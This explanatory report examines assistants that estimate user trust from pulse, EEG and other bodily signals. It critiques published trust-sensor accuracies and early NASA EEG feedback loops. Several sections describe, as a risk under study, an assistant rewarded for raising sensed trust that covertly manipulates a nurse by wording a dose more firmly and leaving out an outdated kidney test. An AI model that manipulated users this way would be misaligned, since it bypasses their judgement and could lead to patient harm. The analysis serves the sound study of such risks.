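# Risks of assistants that optimize against physiologically sensed user trust

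## What is a trust-sensing assistant, and what should it aim for?

A trust-sensing assistant uses bodily signals, such as pulse or sweating, to estimate how much its user trusts it, and changes its behaviour according to the estimate. The idea combines two older lines of work. Psychologists and engineers have long studied why people rely too heavily on autopilots and other automation, or refuse to use it. Affective computing, which the computer scientist Rosalind Picard proposed in the 1990s, aims to build computers that detect and respond to a user's emotional state. The worry is that a trust-sensing assistant may produce a feeling of trust without giving the user better grounds for it.

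Suppose a hospital nurse asks such an assistant for the dose of an antibiotic, and it recommends a reduced dose. Her watch detects a jump in her pulse, which the software classifies as doubt, though she may just have climbed the stairs. The assistant could show her the kidney test it used to calculate the dose, and she might notice that the test is three weeks old. Or it could repeat the recommendation more firmly and leave the test out. Either reply might slow her pulse, but seeing the test helps her judge whether the dose is right, while the firmer wording only makes her feel surer of it. If the dose is wrong, feeling surer makes her less likely to catch the error before it harms the patient.

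### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use imperfect machines, defines trust as a person's attitude that a machine (or another person) will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Much later work has adopted this definition. Felt trust is the trust a person experiences at a given moment, whether or not the machine deserves it. Sensed trust is the machine's estimate of felt trust, and it can be wrong. Reliance is the person's behavior in accepting or overruling the machine's advice or action.

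The distinction between attitude and behaviour comes from social psychology, where Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein described how beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to acts. Other factors intervene along the way. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or distrust it but be too busy to take over. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. They also report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, while the rest caught 18.7%. The questionnaire measured a general disposition, not trust felt during a task, but the result is a reason not to infer carelessness from a trusting attitude.

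Some sociologists doubt that "trust" is the right word. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* that trust between people involves mutual obligations and the possibility of betrayal, whereas a robot can disappoint its user but cannot betray anyone. They cite the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, for whom someone who relies on another remains the judge of the other's actions, while someone who trusts gives up that position. Hertzberg's "reliance" is an attitude, whereas in engineering the word means an act. In his terms, the nurse should rely on the assistant but never trust it. This report keeps the engineering sense of trust because that is what sensors and questionnaires are meant to measure, but a good assistant should still leave the user as the judge of its actions. Wacquez and colleagues also call for robots that detect a breakdown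 in trust and then apologise, explain or change their behaviour. These responses raise the nurse's problem again, since an apology and an explanation may restore the same amount of trust but leave the user knowing very different things.

### Two rates instead of one level

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe an accident in which the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Researchers call the crew's error misuse and the mill operators' error disuse. Over-trust, meaning trust higher than the machine's reliability warrants, tends to produce misuse.

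Calibrated reliance means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Its two measures are the share of correct advice that the user accepts and the share of wrong advice that the user rejects. A low first share is disuse, and a low second share is misuse. Neither share can be inferred from the user's level of trust, as an invented example shows. Anna and Ben each receive 100 yes-or-no recommendations from an assistant that is right 80 times.

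| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Recommendations accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Correct advice accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Right final decisions | 68 | 92 |

Both report trust that exactly matches the assistant's reliability, and both accept the same number of recommendations. But Anna accepts four in five whether the advice is right or wrong, so her choices are unrelated to its quality. She would do better to accept everything, which would give her 80 right decisions. Lee and See's term for part of what she lacks is temporal specificity, which means trust that follows the machine's capability from moment to moment. An assistant that compared only her average trust with its own average reliability would find nothing to correct.

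The last row gives the share of right decisions, r × a + (1 − r) × w, where r is the share of advice that is correct, a is the share of correct advice accepted and w is the share of wrong advice rejected. For Anna that is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Suppose the assistant talks both users into accepting everything. Anna's score rises from 68 to 80 and Ben's falls from 92 to 80, but neither catches any errors. If most users were like Anna, a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that building trust works. The formula also weights all mistakes equally, though accepting a wrong antibiotic dose may do far more harm than rechecking a right one. Developers therefore have to report both a and w.

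The assistant should therefore aim to raise both rates and let felt trust rise or fall with the evidence. When the nurse sees the date on the kidney test, her trust in that recommendation should fall.

### What the sensors record, and what a loop is

Four signals recur in this research. Electrodes on the fingers or wrist measure skin conductance (how easily the skin carries electricity), which rises with sweating and arousal. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Heart rate, which rises with effort as well as stress, is measured by electrodes on the chest or by a light sensor in a watch that tracks pulses of blood under the skin (photoplethysmography). A camera measures pupil size, which changes with room light, mental effort and arousal. None of these signals measures trust directly, so software has to infer it from them, with varying accuracy.

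Adaptive automation changes what it does or shows according to the state of the user or the task. It forms a closed loop when the machine measures the user, acts on the measurement, and then measures the effect of its action. A thermostat is a closed loop with negative feedback, which pushes the measured quantity back towards a target. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker gives positive feedback, which pushes the quantity further away. Much of the evidence about trust-sensing assistants covers only one part of such a loop at a time. Some researchers measure bodily signals but change nothing in response, while others adapt a machine to people's behaviour without using sensors on the body. Lee and See's review is about people and ordinary automation and doesn't cover bodily sensing of trust.

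### Three roles for the same signal

How much the nurse should worry about her watch depends less on the sensor than on what the assistant does with the reading. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why. Informally, a system has an incentive towards a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. To make this more exact, one can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to their effects, and from those effects to its reward. If some path from action to reward runs through the user's trust, the system has an incentive to control that trust.

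A sensed trust signal can serve as an input to the assistant. The program receives a reading that the nurse seems doubtful and offers the kidney test sooner, but its developers score it on something else, such as dosing errors. Raising the trust reading does not in itself improve the score. This is the mildest arrangement, but if the score is based on satisfaction ratings, and trusting users give better ratings, the program can still improve its score by raising trust.

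The signal can also feed a state, an estimate the assistant plans with. Here the program predicts how each reply would shift the nurse's trust and how that shift would change what she does. Even if the program is rewarded only for the right dose, it can then increase its reward by influencing her trust. It has reason to raise her trust when its advice is right and lower it when the advice is wrong, but this keeps her trust calibrated only if the program can detect when its advice is wrong. If it is confident but mistaken about the kidney test, it will plan to overcome the doubt that could lead her to catch the mistake.

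When the signal is the reward, meaning that developers have trained or programmed the assistant to raise it, any reply that raises the reading is rewarded, whatever dose it recommends. The reply can do this without increasing trust, since a slower voice or a suggestion to breathe deeply may settle the nurse's pulse without changing the nurse's opinion of the advice. Carroll and colleagues add two conditions that generally strengthen this kind of incentive: the system can influence people easily, and it is optimized over a long period, which allows changes that no single exchange could produce. An assistant worn on the wrist all day would meet both conditions.

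### When influence becomes manipulation

All of these arrangements influence the user, which is not wrong in itself. A program that orders mathematics exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change its pupils' beliefs, and it would be useless otherwise. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, often without their noticing. Carroll and colleagues break manipulation into four features (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and find difficulties with each.

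A system may not act on an incentive, as defined above, if training is too short or the data too thin. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits without an incentive, by imitating text from the internet. The authors still expect a significant share of manipulative behaviour to come from incentives in training, which are also what a designer can most directly change.

A machine has intent, in the sense used here, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not imply that the machine is conscious, and it does not excuse the designers. It distinguishes a firm sentence that the nurse's assistant happened to produce from a pattern of firm wording whenever her pulse rises. Researchers have not agreed on a test for intent. One approach the paper discusses is to change the causes that shape a system's behaviour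 and see whether the behaviour changes as it would if the system were pursuing the objective. For the nurse's assistant, researchers could remove the link between pulse and reward, retrain the assistant, and check whether the firm wording disappears.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. On this account, someone who knows of the influence and assents to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows of it but does not assent is being coerced. But a person may be only partly aware. The nurse may know that her watch measures her pulse but not that the wording of the advice depends on it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but cautions against tying the two very closely, because the proxy sometimes backfires. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026)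 defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. By that standard, a notice saying "this device reads your pulse" discloses too little, because the user would need to know what the assistant is trying to achieve with the reading.

Harm is the hardest of the four to settle, because we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise and judge which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues quote a definition under which an action is harmful if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. If the reduced dose was correct, the firm wording did the nurse no harm that day, though it may have led her to stop checking. The two rates help somewhat, because a fall in the share of wrong advice she rejects is a harm that an experiment can measure, but they don't measure whether an influence respects a person's autonomy.

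### What exists in 2026

The two most prominent recent examples of machines meant to read the body and respond are a university prototype and a patent application. They concern emotion, and neither is known to optimize trust.

UbiMyTherapist is a mental-health assistant from the University of Ottawa, described in the doctoral thesis *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution* (Al Ghoul, 2026). A light sensor in a smartwatch records the wearer's pulse, and a model classifies their emotional state from this signal and stores the result with a time stamp. When the user types a message, the software adds a summary of recent emotional states, the user's medical history and passages from a textbook of cognitive behavioural therapy to the prompt for GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The bodily signal is therefore an input, and nothing in the design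 rewards GPT-4o for changing it.

Al Ghoul tested the prototype with 24 people, each of whom played a fictional patient in conversations with four versions of the system. The full version scored highest, with 4.58 out of 5 for empathy, against 4.04 for a version that had the textbook but no personal data and 1.63 for plain GPT-4o. These scores are weak evidence about bodily sensing. Because the patients were fictional, the emotional records were simulated, and no live signal reached the model. The full version added the medical history and the emotional record together, so the study cannot separate their effects, and 16 of the 24 participants used that version last. Even so, the University of Ottawa's announcement, *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*, quotes the researcher crediting "real-time emotional context" for the result. Interventions triggered by a smartwatch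 signal alone are still being planned. Participants rated empathy, personalization and similar qualities, but not trust. The study also did not record whether they accepted good advice and rejected bad, so neither of the two rates is available.

Related projects also do not build a full loop around trust. *Integrating Physiological Data with Large Language Models for Empathic Human-AI Interaction* (2024) proposes that wearables could passively inform a chatbot of its user's state. *PsyCounAssist* (2025), a counselling prototype, classifies emotion from the same kind of pulse signal. In *MoodonMove*, Whitmore, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) detect mood with a smartwatch in everyday settings and leave closed-loop interventions to future work. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), published in November, is a field study of a chatbot that uses wearable data to help with stress.

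Meta has proposed a system that goes further, though it has announced no such product. In December 2025 it applied for a patent on a device that records speech through the day and infers emotion from it. The application, US 2026/0182881, became public on 2 July 2026. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* quotes a passage in which a machine-learning model would "interpret verbal and nonverbal cues to determine emotional indicators". According to The Hacker News (2026), the system could also use pupil size, blink rate and eye moisture. It could drive a workout coach that eases off when the wearer seems discouraged and may "admonish" a wearer who seems to be slacking. The coach would come close to a closed loop, but one based on mood rather than trust. However, coaching appears only in the dependent claims, which add detail to the main legal claims. All three independent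 claims cover only emotional analysis.

Other companies have filed patent applications in the same area. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists applications from Microsoft on expressions and body language in meetings, from Amazon on emotion in the voice, and from Nvidia on emotion in audio data. Amazon also sold a wearable, Halo, with a related feature called Tone. From 2020, Tone analysed the pitch and pace of wearers' speech and reported to them how they came across. Amazon closed the Halo line in 2023.

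## How well can bodily signals measure trust?

An assistant that adapts to its user's trust needs a new estimate every minute or so, and people can't fill in a questionnaire that often while working. Engineers have therefore tried to infer trust from signals from the brain, skin, heart and eyes. Most of their published scores lie between 70% and 90%, but these mean little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted as trust and how well always guessing the same answer would have scored. In these experiments, the researchers recorded people's signals and analysed them afterwards, and no machine changed its behaviour in response.

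### The Purdue trust sensor

Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018) at Purdue University largely started this line of work with *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, which presents what they call the first trust sensor to use real-time bodily measurements. They told 48 adults that they would be driving a car with a camera system that detects obstacles. On each trial the screen reported either an obstacle or a clear road, the participant chose "trust" or "distrust", and the screen then showed whether that choice had been correct. The camera system was always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another, because pilot tests had suggested that people would see 50% accuracy as pure chance and trust it least. Some participants had the reliable block first and others had the faulty one first.

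A classifier learns from labelled examples. The researchers labelled every moment in the reliable block "trust" and every moment in the faulty block "distrust", whichever button the participant had pressed. They had checked the assumption behind these labels on a separate group of more than 500 people online, who on average trusted the reliable system and distrusted the faulty one.

Electrodes on the scalp recorded EEG, and two on the fingers recorded skin conductance. Software split the time between each report and the participant's answer into one-second windows that overlapped by half, which gave about 129 windows per person. It then computed 149 numerical features from each window, such as the average frequency of the signal at an electrode, the correlation between the signals at two electrodes, and the size of fast changes in skin conductance. A classifier with more features than examples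 would mostly fit noise, so the researchers searched for a small set that kept errors low and ended with twelve, eleven from EEG and one from skin conductance. For each person, a classifier then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the feature values from each block and assigned each new window to the more probable block.

The researchers excluded three people with abnormal EEG recordings, leaving 45. Mean accuracy was 71.22% with the twelve shared features. It rose to 78.55% when the software chose features separately for each person, using fewer than five on average. Individual accuracy ranged from about 55% to nearly 100%. Judging by the published figures, between 55% and 60% of the windows came from the faulty block, so a program that always answered "distrust" would have been right 55% to 60% of the time.

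The accuracies probably overstate how well the signals measure trust. The researchers randomly divided each person's windows into training and test sets. Because neighbouring windows share half their data, many test windows had a near-copy in the training set. Anything that changes slowly over a session, such as tiredness or drying electrode cream, could also distinguish the reliable block from the faulty one. Swapping the block order between participants does not remove this problem, because each classifier used only one person's data. For the personal models, the software also chose features using the same windows on which it measured accuracy. The analysis left out the last 60 of the 100 trials, in which the system switched unpredictably between reliable and faulty. The results therefore mostly describe settled trust and distrust, whereas an adaptive assistant would need to detect the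 change from one to the other.

The shared-feature model also recognised distrust more reliably than trust, correctly identifying 75 to 79% of distrust windows but only 64 to 65% of trust windows. Akash and colleagues say that mistaking trust for distrust is arguably harmless, "since the goal of the system would be to enhance trust". That argument fails if the goal is calibrated reliance. A machine that reassured people whenever it detected distrust would do so in over a third of the moments when they already trusted it.

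### Later sensors

*Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) describes a University of Michigan simulator study in which drivers rated their trust in an automated car from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. Ratings of 5 or more counted as trust. The best model used heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements to predict trust with an F1 score of 89.1%. F1 is an average (the harmonic mean) of the share of the model's "trust" predictions that were correct and the share of trusting moments it found. But 78% of the ratings counted as trust, so a program that always answered "trust" would have an F1 score of about 88%. The published figures imply that the model caught only about 31% of the distrustful moments. Accuracy with equal numbers of trusting and distrustful moments is a fairer measure of how much information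 the signals contain, and it was 74.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Colorado, is the most thorough recent attempt. Twelve people supervised a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. The system was right 67% or 84% of the time, depending on the day, and gave explanations in either terse or natural language. Every 45 seconds the task paused and participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed with the statement "I trust this autonomous system", using Lee and See's definition of trust. They gave 2,304 ratings over four days. Six kinds of sensor recorded their heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, EEG, eye movements and brain blood oxygen. The study's model of trust used these signals along with a log of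 participants' clicks and their answers to questionnaires about personality and background.

This model reached a Q² of 0.64, so it accounted for 64% of the variation in ratings from trials held out of training. Its typical error was about 13% of the slider's length. That is a good result for something as subjective as trust, but the test trials came from the same twelve people on the same days as the training trials. The model could therefore learn that one participant rates everything high and another rates everything low. The candidate inputs also included a second slider, on which participants reported after each trial how much they had relied on the system. The researchers left testing how much each sensor contributes to future work, so the 0.64 shows only how well bodily signals, clicks and questionnaires predict trust ratings together.

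Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task of predicting trust in people whose data had not been used to train the model. In their laboratory study, released in December 2025, 40 people each read twelve answers to health questions, some written by professionals and some by a language model, and rated their trust in each answer on a questionnaire. The researchers split the ratings at the median into high and low trust, trained models on everyone but one person, and tested them on the person left out. The best model used only eye-tracking data and was right 73% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. With heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature added, the best accuracy was 72%. None of those bodily features correlated significantly with trust, but adding them to models that predicted the exact trust score raised the explained variation from 25% to 35%.

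The eye-tracking result came from the part of the screen where people were filling in the trust questionnaire. Those who trusted an answer less moved their eyes more often over that area. An assistant in ordinary use would have no such questionnaire on the screen.

*Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (Shamszare and Choudhury, 2025) reports the highest accuracy among the newer studies, 83%, but its test set is also the smallest, with only 12 cases. The study filmed the faces and measured the skin conductance of 60 people who were using a health app for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The data contain 60 decisions between a recommendation from an AI and one from a human, and choosing the AI's counted as trust. A model that combined face and skin signals from three to six seconds before the decision was right in 10 of the 12 test cases.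 A model that used the face alone also got 10 right. Always guessing "AI" would have been right in eight cases (67%), but the paper's reported baseline scored only 33% because it never guessed "AI". With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 83% accuracy runs from about 52% to 98%.

In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) looked for the processes in the brain and body that accompany trust, rather than building a classifier. Thirty people listened to songs while three music recommenders predicted whether they would like each one. The recommenders were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, and participants rated their trust after every tenth song.

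| Study | What counted as trust | Main result | Score of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash and colleagues | The machine was in its reliable block | 71.22% accuracy (shared features), 78.55% (personal) | 55–60% |
| Ayoub and colleagues | A rating of 5 or more out of 10 | F1 of 89.1% | F1 of about 88% |
| Rindfuss and colleagues | Position of a slider | Q² of 0.64 | Q² of about 0 |
| Sun and colleagues | A questionnaire score above the median | 73% accuracy | About 50% |
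| Shamszare and Choudhury | Choosing the AI's advice over a human's | 83% accuracy | 67% |
| Cheung and colleagues | The recommender's accuracy, with ratings as a check | No classifier | Not applicable |

### The same signals, other causes

In psychology, a measure has construct validity if it captures what it is named after. A trust sensor can score well and still lack construct validity. Even if distrust always made people sweat, a sweating person might not be distrustful, because effort, surprise and a warm room also make people sweat.

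The Purdue experiment shows how easily other mental states can be mistaken for changes in trust. In the faulty block, participants trusted the system less, but they also faced a choice with no right answer, kept reading that they had been wrong, and probably felt frustrated. Any of these could have changed their brain activity and skin conductance between the report and their answer. Akash and colleagues note that earlier research links the central brain regions in their model with problem complexity, anxiety and mental workload. They link the fast "beta" rhythms, another of their inputs, with emotion. Other engineers have combined beta with slower rhythms to measure how engaged a person is with a task, rather than trust.

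The music experiment tests the problem more directly because it had three levels of accuracy, while Purdue's had two. Rated trust fell as accuracy fell, so a brain signal of trust should have risen or fallen steadily from the 80% system to the 20% system. Instead, power in the theta band (four to eight cycles per second) over the front of the head was lowest for the 80% system and highest for the 50% system, although the difference between the 50% and 20% systems was not statistically reliable. Cheung and colleagues suggest that theta reflects uncertainty. The 20% system was untrustworthy but informative, because its users learned, without being told, to expect a good song after "You will dislike the upcoming song". Only the 50% system gave users no basis for predicting whether they would like the next song. If the researchers had compared only the 80% and 50% systems, they would have found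 a clear difference in theta and could easily have mistaken it for a signal of trust.

Pupil size followed surprise. When the 80% system predicted that a listener would dislike a song and the listener liked it, their pupils widened. The pattern reversed with the 20% system, which would fit with listeners having learned to expect the opposite of what it predicted. Wider pupils before a song also went with a higher rating afterwards, whichever system made the prediction. The researchers tentatively suggest that the listener was already more aroused.

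Signals measured at the same time can also conflict. In the health study, labelling an answer as AI-written raised readers' heart rate variability, which usually indicates calm. It also raised their skin temperature, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of arousal or stress. Whether an assistant classified the label as calming or stressful would therefore depend on which signal it used.

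Better experiments could help separate trust from other influences on bodily signals. Researchers could change how much people trust a machine while keeping the task equally hard, or measure workload and surprise alongside trust and show that the sensor readings still follow trust after accounting for both. Rindfuss and colleagues took some steps in this direction by giving the model the trial number, to allow for boredom and learning, and keeping the movement of the slider out of the recordings. But they acknowledge that their record of how people divided attention between two tasks reflects workload as well as trust.

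### What the label means

A sensor learns to predict the labels it is trained on. Purdue's labels were based on the machine's reliability, on the assumption that trust follows reliability. It often does, but the Michigan simulator study found an exception. Drivers whose car missed half of the hazards rated their trust at 5.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.0 for drivers with a faultless car. When half of the car's takeover requests were false alarms, another group's trust averaged 7.7, not significantly below the faultless condition. Labels based on reliability would have marked the false-alarm group as distrustful even though its drivers reported high trust. Ayoub and colleagues avoided this error by using the drivers' ratings, and they left the false-alarm group out of their model because its trust had not fallen.

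Ratings come closer to felt trust, but a sensor trained on them will share their faults. People may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, or may not know how much they trust a machine until someone asks. Even when the same people are asked in two ways, their answers don't fully agree. In the Colorado experiment, the average slider position accounted for 72% of the variation in scores on a standard twelve-item trust questionnaire completed after each trial. One cannot expect a bodily signal to match either measure perfectly.

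Choices are even further from felt trust. In effect, Shamszare and Choudhury predicted reliance and called it trust. Wacquez and colleagues suggest that much of the research on robots may not be about trust at all, and that doubt applies especially here. Nor can anyone rank these sensors by their scores, since they estimate different things.

### New people, new tasks, moving bodies

In the Purdue results, "general" means that all participants shared one list of features, though each had a separate classifier trained on their own recordings. When the software chose features freely for each person, only eleven of the 149 were useful for four or more of the 45 participants. A new user would therefore have to supply labelled recordings first, including some made while using a machine that is wrong half the time. A hospital cannot recommend wrong antibiotic doses to a nurse just to record how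 her body responds when she distrusts the machine.

Rindfuss and colleagues report that their model predicts a person's trust less accurately when it is trained without any of that person's data, but they give no figure. The model also did worst on two of the participants whose trust swung most sharply. For one of them the typical error was 21% of the scale, against 7% for the person it predicted best. An assistant would most need to detect such swings, because a sudden loss of trust may mean the user has noticed a mistake. In the health study, which did test new people, bodily signals alone explained 1% to 19% of the variation in trust scores, depending on the model.

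None of these studies tested a sensor on a task other than the one it was trained on. This matters because people show trust differently in different tasks. A driver who trusts the car looks at the road less, but a reader who trusted a health answer looked longer at the label that named its source, so a rule learned from the driver would not work for the reader.

Recording quality is another problem. The Purdue team cleaned the skin with alcohol, applied conductive cream, held the room at 22 to 23°C and asked participants to keep their hands still on the desk, but still discarded two of nine EEG channels contaminated by eye movements and blinks. In the Michigan simulator, the researchers attached the skin electrodes to the left foot because participants needed their hands to drive, and they lost 15 of 74 participants to sensor and simulator faults together. Sun and colleagues discarded the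 skin-conductance data of 6 of their 40 readers, mostly because of lost signal or movement, even though the readers were sitting at a screen. The Colorado team had to fill in only 0.24% of its data, but two trained staff fitted the sensors before every session.

A nurse on a ward walks, lifts patients and washes her hands, and these movements can shift an electrode or let outside light reach a watch's sensor. She moves most when she is busy, so bad readings would cluster when she has the least time to check the assistant's advice.

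### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose a sensor avoids all of these problems, matches the Purdue model's accuracy on new users, and raises an alarm whenever it classifies a moment as distrust. Suppose also that its sensitivity (the share of distrustful moments that set off the alarm) and its specificity (the share of all other moments that do not) are both 71%. In the Michigan data, 22% of the ratings fell on the distrustful side, but over half of the drivers had a car that missed half the hazards. Distrust should be rarer with an assistant that usually works, say 10% of moments.

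Out of 1,000 moments, 100 are then distrustful, and the alarm goes off in 71 of them. In the other 900, it goes off by mistake in 29%, or 261. That makes 332 alarms, of which 71 are right, or about 21%. In general, the share of correct alarms is

*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the share of moments with distrust, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. With the Purdue model's actual rates the result is 19 to 20%, and with the personal models it is 25%. For half of the alarms to be right, both sensitivity and specificity would have to reach 90%. A program that never raised an alarm would be right in 90% of moments, far more than the sensor's 71%, and would be useless.

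An alarm is still evidence of distrust, since it raises the probability that the nurse distrusts the advice from 10% to 21%. Whether the assistant should act on it depends on how much harm the action does when the alarm is false, and there are nearly four false alarms for every correct one. If the assistant responds by showing the date of the kidney test, a false alarm only makes the nurse glance at the date. If it responds by repeating its advice more firmly, a false alarm puts pressure on a nurse who had no doubts but perhaps should have had some.

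Waiting for several alarms in a row helps if the errors are independent. The chance of distrust would then rise to 40% after two consecutive alarms and to 62% after three. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A nurse who has just climbed the stairs has a fast pulse for minutes, so one false alarm makes the next more likely.

### The case for measuring the body

The alternatives to bodily signals also have defects. A questionnaire interrupts the work and usually comes at the end of a task, after the moments when trust mattered. Users may also give guarded answers, particularly if the questionnaire is part of their employer's software. Behaviour can be measured without asking questions, but it reveals trust only when the user has something to decide, and even then a busy user may accept advice without trusting it. Bodily signals can be measured continuously, including while the user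 is only watching.

Bodily signals might also give a warning before the person acts. Shamszare and Choudhury got better predictions from the window three to six seconds before a decision than from the last three seconds, which would leave an assistant time to show evidence, but the difference was one test case out of twelve. The Colorado model kept some features from every sensor, and in the health study, adding bodily signals to eye movements improved the prediction of trust scores. Both results suggest that bodily signals work better as a supplement than alone.

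The most interesting argument comes from Akash and colleagues, who point out that someone may act as if they trust a machine while feeling uneasy about it. A sensor that detected this unease would give designers information that ratings and clicks cannot. To show this, researchers would have to find people who report high trust but whose signals suggest doubt, then check whether they later overrule the machine more often than others who gave the same rating. None of these studies made that comparison. As long as researchers train and score sensors on ratings, they can show at best that a sensor reproduces the ratings.

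Bodily signals are best suited to measuring trust when an operator sits at the same console for days, does one task, and has already supplied hours of labelled data. The Colorado experiment met these conditions, and the control room of a remotely guided space mission might too. Even in these settings, asking the operator is a simpler alternative. The researchers obtained their true values for trust by asking one question every 45 seconds, which they consider a minimal interruption. They computed all their estimates afterwards, and expect a live version to need one or two sensors instead of six.

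### What a perfect sensor would miss

Even a future watch that measured felt trust without error could not show whether the nurse trusts the assistant too much or too little, because it would not measure the assistant's reliability. A reading of 80 out of 100 would mean too much trust if the assistant gets 60% of such doses right, and too little if it gets 95% right.

Tracking a user's trust from moment to moment does not by itself show whether that trust is well placed. A perfect sensor could record 80 moments of high trust and 20 of low trust for both Anna and Ben, the invented users who each accepted 80 of 100 recommendations. Only someone who knows which recommendations were wrong can tell that Ben's doubts were mostly about bad advice and Anna's were not.

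In the health study, trust changed for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Sun and colleagues labeled answers "human professional" or "AI" regardless of who had written them, and readers gave an average trust score of 3.80 out of 5 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. A perfect sensor would detect this difference but could not show that the extra trust was unwarranted. Shamszare and Choudhury propose that a health app could use their method to detect over-trust, such as unquestioned acceptance of AI advice. But people also accept good advice without question, and the labels in Shamszare and Choudhury's data record whose recommendation the person chose, not whether it was right.

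To detect over-trust, an assistant needs separate evidence of how reliable its advice is, such as a measured error rate for similar cases, a later laboratory result, or a confidence score that developers have checked against actual errors. In the nurse's case, this evidence is the date on the kidney test, which the software can read without any sensor. Once the assistant finds that the test is three weeks old, it should tell her so, regardless of her pulse.

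## What have experiments with automation driven by brain signals shown?

The trust sensors described so far recorded people's bodies and changed nothing in response. In the 1990s, engineers at NASA had already used EEG to estimate how engaged a person was in a task. They used the estimate to decide whether the person or a computer did the task, and kept measuring as control passed back and forth. These experiments and the ones that followed included both the measurement and the machine's response to it, but the machines adapted to engagement or mental workload, not to trust.

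### The NASA loop

Pilots of highly automated aircraft spend much of a flight watching instruments, and people find it hard to stay alert when they only watch. *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995) describes a system from NASA's Langley Research Center that adjusts how much of the work a person does by hand. "Biocybernetic" means the feedback loop runs through a living body.

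The software sorts the EEG by frequency and computes the power, or strength, of the signal in each band. Theta waves (four to eight cycles per second) tend to grow stronger with drowsiness, alpha waves (8 to 13) with relaxed wakefulness, and beta waves (13 to 22) with alertness. The engagement index combines the three:

engagement index = beta / (alpha + theta).

Later versions multiply the result by 20 to give convenient numbers. Suppose beta makes up 20% of a person's EEG power, alpha 25% and theta 20%. The scaled index is 20 × 20/(25 + 20), or 8.9. If the person becomes more alert and beta rises to 25% while alpha falls to 20%, the index rises to 12.5.

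Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the experiment at Old Dominion University in Virginia. Participants either used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross in the middle of a screen (manual mode) or watched the computer do it (automatic mode). The software updated the index every two seconds. If the index was falling, the participant took control, because steering should raise engagement. If it was rising, the computer took over. This is negative feedback, because each switch should reverse the change in engagement that triggered it.

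### Reversing the feedback

To choose among four candidate formulas for the index, Pope and colleagues also ran the task with the switching rule reversed, rather than comparing each formula with a questionnaire. Under this positive feedback, a rising index gave the participant the joystick, which should raise the index further, and a falling index gave the task to the computer, which should lower it further. With a good index, operation should be stable under negative feedback, meaning short, regular turns in each mode, and unstable under positive feedback, meaning long, irregular turns. Of the four, beta/(alpha + theta) performed best, though the study had only six participants.

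If an index had nothing to do with the task and drifted at random, reversing the rule would only exchange the labels "manual" and "automatic", and the average number of switches would stay the same. If that number changes, switching the task must be affecting the signal. This is better evidence than a correlation, which is all that supports the trust sensors.

However, the test cannot show what the signal means. A motion sensor strapped to the joystick hand would pass, because the hand moves in manual mode and rests in automatic mode. Freeman (2000) acknowledges in *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters* that it was unclear how the constant small movements of tracking affected the EEG system. A trust sensor could similarly pass if the assistant's slower voice calms the nurse's pulse without changing her opinion of the advice.

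### Better than what?

The 1995 Old Dominion study had 36 participants, twelve for each of three indices, who alternated between four-minute blocks of negative and positive feedback. Only beta/(alpha + theta) consistently produced more switches under negative feedback. Freeman also examined whether the loop improved task performance, using tracking data from the last 18 participants. Their average error was 11.07 under negative feedback and 12.03 under positive feedback, a difference of 8%. The improvement did not depend significantly on which index drove the system, although only one index had produced the expected switching pattern. With six people per index, the study could easily have missed such a dependence, but the result still leaves it uncertain whether people tracked better because the system had measured their engagement well.

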